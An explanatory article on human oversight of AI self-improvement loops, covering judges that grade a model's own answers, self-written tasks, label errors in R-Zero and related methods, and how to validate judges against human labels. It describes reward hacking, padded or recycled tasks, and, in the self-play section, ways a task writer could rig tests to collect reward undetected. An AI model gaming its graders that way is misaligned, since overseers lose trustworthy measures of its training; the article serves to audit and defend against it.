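# Human oversight of AI models that write and grade their own training data

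## How a model comes to write, answer and grade its own training data

Developers build a large language model in two stages. They first train it to predict text, using a very large collection of text. They then train it further on tasks. The model answers, a person or a program scores the answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. People used to supply most of the tasks and nearly all of the scores. In a self-improvement loop, developers train the next version of a model on the model's own outputs, which that model or another one has scored. In the most complete loops, a model also writes the tasks.

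Human oversight of such a loop means finding out whether its scores were right, and having the power to reject a new version or halt training when they were not. Thousands of tasks can pass through the loop without anyone reading one. The score is the loop's only measure of success, and the system that produces it makes errors.

### The parts of the loop

A task writer, also called the challenger or proposer, invents the training tasks. The solver, often called the policy, is the model being trained, and it answers the tasks. A judge, also a language model, scores the answers, often without a correct answer to compare them against. A filter removes what training cannot use, such as near-duplicate tasks or tasks on which every answer got the same score. The update then changes the solver's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. One pass through this loop is a round. A single model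 can be task writer, solver and judge at once, and it matters to anyone checking the loop whether the judge changes along with the solver or stays frozen at an earlier version.

Most loops update the model through either preference training or reinforcement learning. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same task, with one marked as better. The update makes the better answer more probable and the worse one less probable. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a separate scoring model. In reinforcement learning, the solver attempts a task, usually several times, and a grader gives each attempt a number. The update then raises the probability of the attempts that scored above the rest. Neither procedure includes a check on whether these judgements are correct, so a wrong answer marked as better is reinforced just as a right one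 would be.

That makes reward hacking possible, which means raising the score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as models converging on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Reward hacking was among the top concerns of people the research group Epoch AI interviewed about the training tasks and graders used in reinforcement learning.

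### One round of Self-Rewarding Language Models

The best-known early example is *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), in which researchers at Meta and New York University trained Llama 2 70B partly on its own grades. They started with 3,200 pairs of prompts and answers that people had written for Open Assistant, a public dataset. They added 1,630 examples of how to grade answers. Open Assistant included human rankings of competing answers but no written reasons or scores, so an early version of the model wrote those, and the researchers kept the ones whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. Training on these two sets produced Model 1.

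The loop then began with a fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writing new prompts modelled on eight examples at a time (six from the human data and two machine-made). Filters removed prompts that were too similar to existing ones, contained certain keywords or had an unsuitable length. Model 1 wrote four answers to each prompt, then graded its own answers out of five on a written scale that adds points for qualities such as relevance, coverage and clarity. Because the grades varied between attempts, the researchers averaged three grades for each answer.

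If the four answers averaged 4.3, 4.0, 3.7 and 3.0, the best and worst became a preference pair and the middle two were discarded. If the top and bottom scores were equal, the prompt was discarded. DPO on the resulting 3,964 pairs turned Model 1 into Model 2. Model 2 then answered prompts and scored its own answers in the same way, producing 6,942 pairs for training Model 3. The paper counts three iterations, but only two used the model's own scores, because Model 1 was trained only on the seed data.

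At the start, people wrote the seed answers and made the rankings behind the judging examples. The model's scores alone then determined the winner and loser in each of the 10,906 pairs. At the end, some of the authors compared answers blind on 50 test prompts, and the team tested each model's judging against held-out human rankings.

When GPT-4 chose between answers, Model 2 beat Model 1 in 55.5% of comparisons and lost 11.7%, and Model 3 beat Model 2 by a similar margin. In blind comparisons, people also preferred the later models' answers. The model's judging seemed to improve too: its ordering of two answers matched the human ordering 78.7% of the time for Model 1 and 81.7% for Model 3. But the average answer more than doubled in length between Model 1 and Model 3, and language models used as judges are known to favour long answers. Yuan and colleagues said that length might explain part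 of the gain and left open whether reward hacking had occurred. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with known answers, the score fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. The experiment showed that people and GPT-4 preferred the later models' answers, but it did not show that those answers were more often correct.

In one side experiment, a model trained without the 1,630 judging examples often failed to follow the scoring format, and its scores bunched at 4 out of 5. This left the filter with few unequal scores, so the next round got 541 pairs instead of 3,964. Because so much depends on the judge, a later method, Meta-Rewarding, also has the model grade its own grading.

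### Why developers want a model as judge

The most obvious reason is cost. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading answers against written criteria, reports a 50-step reinforcement-learning run in which the judge, a commercial Gemini model, cost about $12 in total. With 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, the judge graded about 12,800 answers for roughly a tenth of a cent each, using an average of more than seven criteria per prompt. No human annotator works at that price or could grade that many answers overnight. Using the model being trained as the judge can save more, because nobody has to train or run a separate scoring model. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) reports lower training costs for this reason, though only for medical questions.

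Human skill is the other limit. Yuan and colleagues argued that a scoring model trained on human preferences may never surpass the people who supplied them, and that a frozen scoring model cannot improve as the solver does. On this view, for models to exceed human ability at a task, the feedback must exceed it too.

All of this helps only if a model judges answers better than it produces them. There is reason to hope it does, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one, a difference researchers call the generator–verifier gap. In the number puzzle Countdown, for example, a player has to reach a target from a set of given numbers. The player has to search for a way to make 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7, but can check that 7 × 3 − 2 = 19 in two steps of arithmetic.

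Developers have acted on these arguments for several years. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described an early training method in which an AI, instead of people, chose the less harmful of two answers, guided by a list of written principles. The Chinese company DeepSeek wrote in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that feedback on open-ended questions came from the model's own judgments, combined by voting. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the network being trained also judges answers to tasks that are hard to verify. It grades them against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains both its answering and its judging, with only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

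So by 2026 self-grading was part of how a leading developer trained its main model. It is harder to say how common the complete loop is, in which a model also writes the tasks. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, observe that AI systems increasingly use experience and feedback to make lasting changes to themselves, but this description also covers systems that rewrite their prompts, memories or tools. The best-documented complete loops, such as R-Zero, in which one copy of a model sets problems for another, are research projects on fairly small models. Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, conclude that systems can keep useful changes and sometimes get better at producing them, but that unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement remains unproven. They count the quality of feedback and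 independent validation among the main constraints.

### The case in favour: RLSR

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) had one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write practice integrals, solve them, and mark each solution correct or incorrect without an answer key. They called the method RLSR, for reinforcement learning from self reward. It used the task-writing method from the team's earlier system, *LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025), which makes easier and harder variants of a problem. RLSR replaced LADDER's numerical check of the answers with a model's judgment.

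After training, the model scored 43% on the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a university contest in solving integrals. The paper reports this as an 8% improvement over the untrained model and compares it with 42% for GPT-4o, a much larger system. The exam has only 20 problems, so the one-point lead amounts to a fifth of a problem and means little. The team also designed the practice integrals to resemble the exam's problems, so the gain is stronger evidence that practice on similar problems helps than that the model improved at mathematics in general. It is still a real gain, and the researchers marked the final exam answers by hand instead of relying on the judge.

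In another of the paper's experiments, which used simpler integrals with known solutions, the judge accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones at a rate of around 10%, but the solver still improved. In a separate run, GPT-4o judged a solver that was already better at integrals than it was (50% against 42% on the exam), and the solver's score rose to 67%. This is decent evidence for the generator–verifier gap, because the judge's verdicts were useful even though it could not have solved many of the problems itself.

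On Countdown, Simonds and colleagues tried four wordings of the judge's instructions. Under the most explicit one, training went about as well as it did with a program checking the arithmetic. Under the other three, the solver found answers that the judge accepted and the program rejected, so the judge's scores diverged from the true ones. The team could tell which wordings worked because a program can check Countdown answers. The three wordings failed even though the team had frozen the judge and shown it only the final answer.

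The asymmetry also has limits. *S3Gym* (2026), a study of agents that test and score themselves, found self-judging only partly reliable. In chess, the agents' verdicts on their own moves matched the real outcome at a rate close to chance. A move's quality depends on the opponent's reply and on positions several turns later, so there is no short way to check it. A lot of the work people want to hand to AI is more like chess than Countdown in this respect.

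### Where a verdict can come from

What a score is worth depends on its source, and the sources differ in how far outside the model they lie.

The grader most independent of the model is a program that tests the answer, such as a proof checker, a calculator or a suite of software tests. Its result does not depend on the model's judgment or on how persuasive the answer is. But the check can be too narrow. Tests cover only the cases someone thought of, and a proof checker confirms the statement as written, which may differ from what was meant.

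A stored reference answer is nearly as independent of the models, provided it came from people or a trusted calculation. The check compares the model's answer with the stored one, so it can fail when the stored answer is wrong or when a correct answer is in a form that the comparison doesn't match. Program runs, reference answers and human labels are all outside checks, meaning they provide evidence of correctness that does not come from the models in the loop.

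Answers can also be graded by agreement among the model's own samples. The solver answers the same question many times, and the most frequent answer counts as correct. This is a self-made label, meaning an answer treated as correct because the model produced or preferred it. This method filters out random slips, but if the model makes the same mistake nearly every time, the wrong answer is counted as correct.

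The last source is the opinion of a judge that reads the answer with no reference to compare it against. Zhou (2026) writes in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that such a judge has no access to the truth and can only assess whether an answer looks correct. A judge model from another company is literally outside the solver, but its verdict is still an opinion.

A grader further removed from the model does not always train it better. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", and changed only the grader. They scored the results from 0 to 100, with 50 for admitting ignorance. On one question set, Llama-3.1-8B began at 80.7. It reached 83.7 when trained against an answer key and 82.9 when trained on its own majority vote, but fell to 69.0 when trained with a separate 9-billion-parameter judge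 at a strict setting. On a harder set, the model trained with the strict judge scored higher than both of the others. The grader's distance from the model is a better guide to whether anyone can tell that its verdicts are wrong than to how well the model will perform after training.

### The errors that the loop cannot see

A judge can err by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one, so two numbers are needed to describe its accuracy. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Zhou measured both for Qwen3-4B as it graded its own answers to the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, before any training on those grades. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

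| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 266 | 10 | 276 |
| Wrong answers | 679 | 364 | 1,043 |
| All answers | 945 | 374 | 1,319 |

This judge accepted 266 of 276 correct answers, a true-positive rate of 96%, and 679 of 1,043 incorrect answers, a false-positive rate of 65%. It would look excellent if tested only on correct answers, but just 28% of the 945 answers it accepted were correct.

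Only the bottom row is available inside the loop. The judge accepted 945 of 1,319 answers, or 72%, but a perfect judge grading a much better solver could have produced the same figure. Filling in the two rows above requires knowing which answers were correct. Zhou had an answer key that the judge never saw, so he could calculate the judge–truth gap, which is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. The gap was 72% minus 21%, or 51 percentage points.

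Training on such verdicts can widen the gap between how many answers the judge accepts and how many are correct. After two rounds in which the model learned from its own grades, the judge accepted 94% of answers, while 20% of answers were correct. In this test, Zhou had the model answer without working through the problem first, to keep its accuracy low. When the model could reason in full, about four in five of its answers were correct, and the gap after training was around 10 percentage points. A more accurate model gives the judge fewer wrong answers to accept. But developers mostly want these loops for tasks at the edge of what a model can do, where it gets many answers wrong.

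Adding judges from other model families catches fewer wrong answers than it would if the judges' mistakes were independent. Zhou tried two such judges on the same untrained answers. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of the wrong ones and Gemma-3-12B accepted 76%, compared with 65% for the original judge. If their mistakes were independent, a panel that required all three to agree would accept about 24% of the wrong answers (0.65 × 0.48 × 0.76), but it accepted 44%. Yue and Vance found that four judges from four different labs also tended to reject the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

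A panel of that kind removes some errors, and a stronger judge may remove more. In the RLSR experiments, GPT-4o was much harder to fool than the 7-billion-parameter judge. But each added model has its own true-positive and false-positive rates, which can't be inferred from how often it agrees with the first judge. Measuring those rates requires answers that someone has marked right or wrong by other means.

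## Vetting the tasks the model sets itself

An answer can be graded as right or wrong only if the task has a correct answer, and tasks that models write for themselves do not always have one. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) includes some of the maths questions that a model wrote during a self-improvement loop. One is to find the smallest positive integer n such that n² has exactly twice as many divisors as n. No such number exists, because a square always has an odd number of divisors and twice a whole number is even. Li and colleagues chose the question to illustrate how difficulty grew from round to round, described its condition as straightforward, and did not mention that no number meets it.

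If a question like this passes the filter, the loop still assigns it an answer, and training rewards the solver for matching that answer.

### What can be wrong with a task, and how it shows

When a task has no answer, the solver's attempts usually produce many different values, but most will agree if they make the same false assumption. Some tasks have no answer because part of the task is missing. In *A-RSI*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that about 16% of the released images from MM-Zero, a loop that writes questions about images, were almost entirely black.

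An ambiguous task has more than one defensible answer. In another question from *R-Diverse*, a mayor gives each of 20 houses "a unique color" from a palette of 10, and neighbouring houses must differ. If every house needs a colour that no other house has, this is impossible. If "unique" means one colour per house, there are 10 × 9¹⁹ ways to do it. The recorded answers to such a task tend to form two large groups, each supported by sensible working.

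A wrong stored answer is harder to spot because its record looks like any other, with a question, an answer and some attempts that match. Indirect signs include a narrow majority among the solver's attempts or a disagreement between the task writer and the solver. In MM-Zero, the task writer's own answer matched the solver's majority answer only 5% to 12% of the time, so at least one of the two was nearly always wrong.

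Trivial tasks can look difficult when a model's attempts at them disagree. One question is to find the smallest perfect cube whose digits multiply to a perfect square and which has no prime factor below 10. The answer is 1, and a filter can drop the question if every attempt gives it. But if the model searches for a less trivial number in half of its attempts, the answers disagree and the question looks hard.

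Reviewers can detect repetition only by comparing the questions with those from earlier rounds, because each question may be sound on its own.

### R-Zero

In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) set out to train a model without any tasks or answers from people. They made two copies of a base model, one to write tasks and one to solve them, and trained the copies in turn.

The task writer trains first, while the solver stays frozen. It writes a maths question, the solver answers ten times, and the most frequent answer becomes the self-made label. If p is the share of the ten answers that match this label, the task writer's reward is

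r = 1 − 2 |p − ½|

The reward is 1 when five of the solver's ten answers agree, 0.6 when seven agree and 0 when all ten do. This is meant to produce questions that the solver answers correctly about half the time, on the theory that a learner gains most from tasks at the edge of its ability. But the reward depends on whether the solver's answers agree, not on whether they are correct. Repetition then lowers the reward. A program groups questions with similar wording, and each question in a group that makes up a tenth of the batch loses 0.1.

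The updated task writer then produces 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. A filter keeps a question only if three to seven of its ten answers match the majority answer. The solver trains on the remaining questions, earning a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 otherwise.

The method worked at first, raising Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven maths benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds (another table in the paper gives the final score as 49.9). Its average on three tests of general reasoning rose from 26.3 to 31.2, a smaller gain than the 7.5 points in the paper's abstract.

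Huang and colleagues checked how many labels were correct on 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, treating GPT-4o's answers as the truth. In an appendix, they repeated the check with Gemini and included a fourth round.

| Round | Labels that match GPT-4o | Labels that match Gemini | Average maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 49% | 49.1 |
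| 4 | not reported | 42% | 46.5 |

A drop from 79% to 63% is too large to be chance at 200 questions a round, and both reference models show the same trend. The percentages themselves are much less certain, because the two reference models differ by 14 points on the third round, no person checked either model's answers, and neither model can give a correct answer to a question that has none.

### Why harder tasks get worse labels

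R-Zero throws out the questions whose labels are most likely to be correct. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15, but ten attempts produce 12 five times, 15 three times and two other numbers. Because half the answers agree, the task writer earns the full reward, the filter keeps the question, and the solver trains towards the wrong answer, 12. If nine of the ten attempts had produced 15, the label would have been right, but the reward would have been only 0.2 and the filter would have discarded the question.

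This does limited damage while the questions are within the solver's reach, because the correct answer gets about half the votes and the wrong answers are scattered. As the questions get harder, the correct answer gets fewer votes, and an answer with half the votes is more often a common mistake. The questions in R-Zero did get harder. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, the solver from the first round got 59% of first-round questions right and 47% of third-round questions. Ambiguous questions add to the problem because they also split the vote, so the task writer gets as much reward for them as for difficult ones.

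The filter's lower limit removes some of the worst material. When Huang and colleagues switched the filter off, the general reasoning average fell from 31.2 to 26.7. Using separate models to write and solve the tasks also helped. When one model did both, label accuracy, measured against Gemini's answers, fell from 63% to 33% by the third round, and the maths score peaked after the first round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote.

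Wrong labels are probably not the whole reason for the later decline. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to get worse after the first round, when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when 49% of its labels were right. Training does not seem to fail at a fixed level of label accuracy. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on self-made data also makes a model lose variety, and this loss is one of several ways majority-vote training can collapse.

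### Variety that is only in the wording

When Li and colleagues ran R-Zero for longer, the 4-billion-parameter model had dropped to 42.9 on the maths benchmarks by the fifth round, almost exactly where it started. They blame repetition that R-Zero's penalty cannot detect. The penalty compares only wording, and only within the current batch, so the task writer can reuse last round's questions or reword the same problem. Three questions in their question bank asked for the number of ways to arrange the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent, and others differed only in their numbers.

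As R-Zero's training went on, its penalty for repetition fell while actual repetition rose. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds, and the share it called duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. Those percentages are probably too high, because the researchers told GPT-4o to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt and to count any two questions that need the same technique as duplicates. The upward trend is better evidence, as is the comparison with Li and colleagues' own method, for which the share fell from 59% to 53% on the same test.

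R-Diverse has a second model turn each question into a short program that would solve it. The task writer then loses reward if the program resembles those from the current round or any earlier one. With this change, and some old questions mixed back into training, the maths score rose for all five rounds and reached 52.6. However, the labels still come from a majority vote. The instructions for writing the programs also tell the model to guess what was intended if a question is ambiguous or flawed, and not to complain, so this step hides faulty questions that it could have flagged.

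Simple counts of variety can mislead as well. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, measured the variety of word pairs in R-Zero's questions. It fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, then recovered, mainly because the questions had become much longer. The researchers regard the extra length as reward hacking by the task writer.

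### How a task writer can win without teaching anything

A more capable task writer could make these problems worse. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to plant bugs in real software projects and to repair them. The reward for planting a bug is highest when a few repair attempts succeed and most fail, and with eight attempts per bug, the best target is a success rate of about 20%.

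Wei and colleagues argue that when one side of a game sets the other's tasks, it can find a stronger strategy without forcing its opponent to improve, unlike a player in Go. The task writer could, for example, write a software test that passes at random 20% of the time. It would then collect close to its maximum reward indefinitely, whatever the solver did, and the solver would learn nothing.

The obvious rules against this can be evaded. If a test must give the same result every time, it can compute a pass or fail from the text of the solver's code, so that the result looks random but is repeatable. If the original, bug-free code must pass, the test can detect that code and always pass it. If the task writer may not touch the tests, it can hide the random failure in the program and scramble the rest of the code so thoroughly that nobody can find it. Wei and colleagues see no complete defence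 in theory as long as the task writer can write arbitrary programs.

In a second strategy, which needs no sabotage, the task writer sticks to one skill and adjusts a single setting, for example by adding digits to a long multiplication until the solver fails often enough. The solver never masters multiplication of unlimited length, so the task writer can do this forever without covering any other skill. Wei and colleagues note that this could also happen in loops where the task writer has less freedom.

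These arguments concern what a task writer could do, and Wei and colleagues do not report that theirs did it. Their solver improved by 10.4 and 7.8 points on two benchmarks of real software problems and did better than a version trained on human-written tasks. They also think a model unaware of its own situation might never find such strategies. But milder versions have already appeared in R-Zero's recycled and padded questions. Wei and colleagues advise basing tasks on large amounts of real material and keeping the task writer from drifting far from its original instructions.

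### Four remedies compared

Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, restricts the loop to programming tasks, so that running the code in Python can replace the majority vote. This leaves a narrow range of tasks. Wei and colleagues argue that a person could learn every detail of Python from an interpreter alone, but little of what real software contains.

In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the task writer reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents, writes a question about it and takes the answer from the text. The solver has to answer without seeing the passage. The task writer again gets the highest reward when half the attempts succeed, but success now means matching the document's answer instead of the majority's. This improves on R-Zero. If the stored answer is wrong, usually no attempt matches it, so the task writer gets almost no reward and the solver learns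 nothing from the task. The weakness is that a model still writes the question and picks out the answer. The loop's validity check covers only the output's format, so a question that makes no sense without its passage can get through.

Yu and colleagues' method, R-Few, shows the task writer up to five human-written examples before it writes a question, and the solver also trains on the human examples. They tested it with about 2,300 and 11,600 examples, which are 1% and 5% of a set of 232,000. Those numbers are small for the field, but checking that many examples is still a lot of work. Answers to the machine-written questions still come from a majority vote.

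Yu and colleagues compared the average scores of these methods on nine benchmarks of maths and general reasoning:

| Method | Where the stored answer comes from | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | a program run | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | majority vote | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | a document | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% | majority vote, plus human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
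| R-Few, 5% | majority vote, plus human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |

They ran R-Zero themselves but took the figures for Absolute Zero and SPICE from the SPICE paper, so small differences mean little. Absolute Zero has the most dependable answers but the smallest gains. Benchmark scores reflect the range of the tasks as well as their correctness, so a developer can't use them to tell whether the tasks were sound.

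*A-RSI* comes closest to a proper audit. Its tasks are questions about charts, tables, shapes and counting. Before training, a model writes a fixed library of programs, each of which produces a picture, a question and an answer from the same data. For example, a program might draw bars of height 18 and 11, ask how much taller the first one is, and store 7. The team selected 1,000 tasks used in training, 200 from each of five groups of programs, and finalized the list before recomputing any answers. Independent solvers' answers matched all 1,000 stored answers. To test the audit, the team planted 4,000 defects, such as altered answers and damaged images, and the checks caught all of them.

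Finding no errors in 1,000 recomputed answers is strong evidence that the arithmetic is right, although the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. It is weaker evidence that the questions are sound, because recomputing an answer from the underlying data won't always expose an ambiguous question. A separate check found five charts with questions that asked for the "third highest" value when there was a tie. The program that compares answers also had a flaw. On 110 multiple-choice questions, it accepted responses that began with the right option and then added a contradictory or irrelevant ending. But when the team rescored 16,000 real training responses with a stricter version, only one score changed.

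*A-RSI* also gives some reason to doubt that a loop needs to seek out difficult tasks. Favouring new tasks that the model solved between one and seven times out of eight gave a final score 1.9 points lower than choosing tasks at random. Choosing only tasks it always failed lowered the score by 2.4 points. Wei and colleagues likewise found almost no benefit from rewarding the task writer for difficulty, compared with rewarding it just for valid bugs. R-Zero's results point the other way, since the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 45.0 with an untrained task writer and 49.9 with a trained one. Each arm of the *A-RSI* comparison was a single run, so the question is far from settled. Still, dropping the reward for difficulty seems to do little harm to performance when a program supplies the answers, and it removes the main incentive to write ambiguous or rigged tasks.

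### A vetting procedure

To vet the tasks, the developer needs the loop to save each task's text and round, the task writer's own answer, every attempt by the solver, the stored answer and its source, and whether training used the task. Rejected tasks are worth saving too, because they show what kinds of tasks the reward is encouraging the task writer to produce.

Software can reject a task without human help if:

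- its format is broken, its image is blank or its code does not run;
- its program or tests give different results on repeated runs, or a test inspects the text of the solver's code;
- it plants a software bug that breaks no tests, or changes files that have nothing to do with the failure (Wei and colleagues check this by restoring one file at a time);
- it needs the same method of solution as many tasks from any earlier round, whatever its wording;
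- every attempt gets the same score, so that the solver has nothing to learn from it;
- it overlaps with the holdout, the test cases that the loop must never see.

A person should review other warning signs, since deleting the tasks automatically would hide the problem. These signs include answers that split into two large groups, a task writer's answer that differs from the stored one, an independent solver's answer that differs from both, and questions that keep getting longer. In software tasks, a person should also review code that is unusually hard to read.

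The flagged tasks show what kinds of fault exist, but not how common the faults are. Measuring that takes a random sample of the tasks used in training, after all the filters have been applied. As in *A-RSI*, the auditor should choose the sample before anyone looks at the answers and include every type of task. The lower the error rate the audit has to confirm, the larger the sample must be. Each round needs a new sample because the model that writes the tasks has changed since the previous round.

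A reviewer should read each sampled task without its stored answer and decide whether it has exactly one answer. They should then solve it, look for a shortcut such as n = 1, and only then compare their result with the stored answer. They should also note which skill the task exercises, so that someone can count the skills across rounds. If they can't solve the task, they should mark it undecided. Counting it as correct would make the hardest tasks look the most reliable, when those are the tasks where R-Zero's labels were worst.

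The results for each round are then the share of tasks with no single answer, the share with a wrong stored answer, the share with no verdict, and the tally of skills. These checks are still needed when benchmark scores rise, because many labels can be wrong even then. R-Zero's average maths score peaked in the third round, when more than a third of its labels were wrong, judging by GPT-4o's answers.

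## Testing the judge against human labels before training

Even a task with exactly one correct answer is no use for training if the judge can't tell that answer from a wrong one. To find out how often it can, developers compare its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same answers. They choose the cases, have people label them, measure how much those people agree with each other, and then test the judge. If a program or a trusted answer key can settle whether an answer is right, developers can use that instead of human labels.

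The test should come before training because once the solver starts learning from the judge's verdicts, it may write more of the wrong answers that the judge accepts.

### Choosing and labelling the cases

The test cases should be the solver's answers to tasks from the loop's own task writer. A judge's error rates depend on the kind of task and on which model wrote the answer, so a good result on a public set of graded answers may not carry over to the loop, though such a set is easier to get.

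The sample also needs plenty of wrong answers, because the false-positive rate is measured only on them. If the solver is right 90% of the time, 100 random answers will include about 10 wrong ones. If the judge accepts three of those ten, its measured false-positive rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%. With 30 accepted out of 100 wrong answers, the range narrows to between 22% and 40%. The developer can't know which answers are wrong before labelling, but can draw more cases from hard tasks, where wrong answers are common.

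At least two people should label each case separately, following the same written criteria as the judge. They shouldn't see the judge's verdict, which could sway them, or know which model wrote the answer.

The software that records the labels needs checking too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that turned contract reviewers' feedback into labels but recorded "no violation" whenever a certain piece of text was missing, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. Comparing a few dozen stored labels with the original comments would probably expose such a fault.

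### When the people disagree

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) asked three researchers to say which answer was better in each of 400 pairs, or call a tie. They excluded one researcher under quality criteria set in advance. The other two gave the same label to 266 pairs, or 66.5%.

On the 134 pairs where the two people disagreed, a judge can match at most one of them, so even a judge that matched both people on every other pair would agree with them at most 83% of the time on average.

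How researchers handle disputed cases affects the result. Awuni and colleagues used only the 266 undisputed pairs, on which a panel of four judges matched the human label 57.1% of the time. Always giving the most common label would have scored 42.1%. Leaving out disputed cases probably inflates a judge's score, since they tend to be the hard ones. In Wahi's project, senior engineers discussed their differences until they agreed. That gives every case a label, but the final labels don't show how often the engineers had disagreed.

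It is safer to save the labels people gave before any discussion and to report the judge's results both with and without the disputed cases, because the judge will have to score similar cases in the training loop. If people disagree about a large share of the answers, the criteria may be too vague for any judge to apply, and the developer should fix them before concluding that the judge is faulty.

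### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose a person and a judge each call 90 out of 100 answers good, and they agree on 90 of the 100. The counts must then be:

| | Judge says good | Judge says bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person says good | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Person says bad | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

This judge accepted half of the bad answers despite agreeing with the human labels 90% of the time. Most of the agreement comes from the judge and the human labelers both calling nearly everything good. If each had labeled a random 90% of the answers "good", they would both have said "good" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and "bad" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), for 82% agreement by chance.

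Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A judge that called all 100 answers good would also agree with the person 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0. The two researchers in Awuni and colleagues' study had a raw agreement of only 66.5%, but their kappa was 0.48, slightly higher than in this example.

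Average error on a numerical scale can mislead in the same way. In an early version of Wahi's project, a judge rated code from 1 to 5 while another model rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to human ones. One rewrite deleted the scoring criteria. The judge's replies became unreadable, so the software filled in a 3 for every rating. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system picked the broken version as the best.

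### Which way the judge errs

Two judges can have the same kappa even if one is too lenient and the other too strict. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are correct. A lenient judge accepts all 50 and also 20 wrong ones, while a strict judge accepts 30 of the correct answers and no wrong ones. Both agree with the human labels 80% of the time and have a kappa of 0.6. But in training, the lenient judge would reward 20 wrong answers, and the strict one would fail to reward 20 correct ones. Strictness can also do harm. In Yue and Vance's experiments, a strict judge made a model considerably worse on one set of questions. The test results should therefore include the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates as well as kappa.

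It also matters whether the judge's errors follow a pattern. If a judge errs at random, and not too often, correct answers still score higher on average than wrong ones, so training moves the solver toward correct answers. This may be why the solver in the RLSR experiments improved despite its judge's mistakes. But if the judge consistently accepts one kind of wrong answer, the solver can raise its score by producing more of that kind.

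Wahi gives three examples of a consistent error in which the judge approved of faulty code that looked tidy. One program kept reserving memory without releasing it and would eventually crash under load. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, and the human expert gave it 1. Another had a similar leak and got a 4 from the judge and a 2 from the expert. The third contained working passwords and silently discarded every error, which the judge praised as defensive programming. A solver trained on these ratings could learn to write neat code that fails in use. Someone should therefore count the wrong answers that the judge accepted and also read them to see what they have in common.

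### Six attempts to improve a judge

Wahi tried to improve a poor result by rewriting the code judge's instructions, and measured how often the judge's rating exactly matched the reference rating on 54 directories of code.

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original criteria | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions, to reduce leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
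| 3 | Upper limits on scores for memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Upper limits on scores for a second kind of leak | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Rewriting the criteria four times did not increase the number of exact matches. The last change kept the wording of the criteria but had the judge write its reasons before its score. A language model writes its output in order, so a score that comes first can't draw on the reasons that follow. Wahi thinks the judge had been committing to a score and then making up a justification.

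The percentages make the improvement look larger than it is. The judge matched 25 of the 54 ratings at the start, 23 in round 5 and 28 in round 6. Each version ran only once, although Wahi says repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by no more than one case. All the models came from one family. Still, putting the reasons first takes almost no effort, so it is worth trying on other judges.

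A more serious weakness of the reference ratings is that engineers rated only 15 of the 54 directories. A model rated the other 39, after Wahi's team had tuned it until its ratings were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. Most of the table therefore shows how well one model agreed with another.

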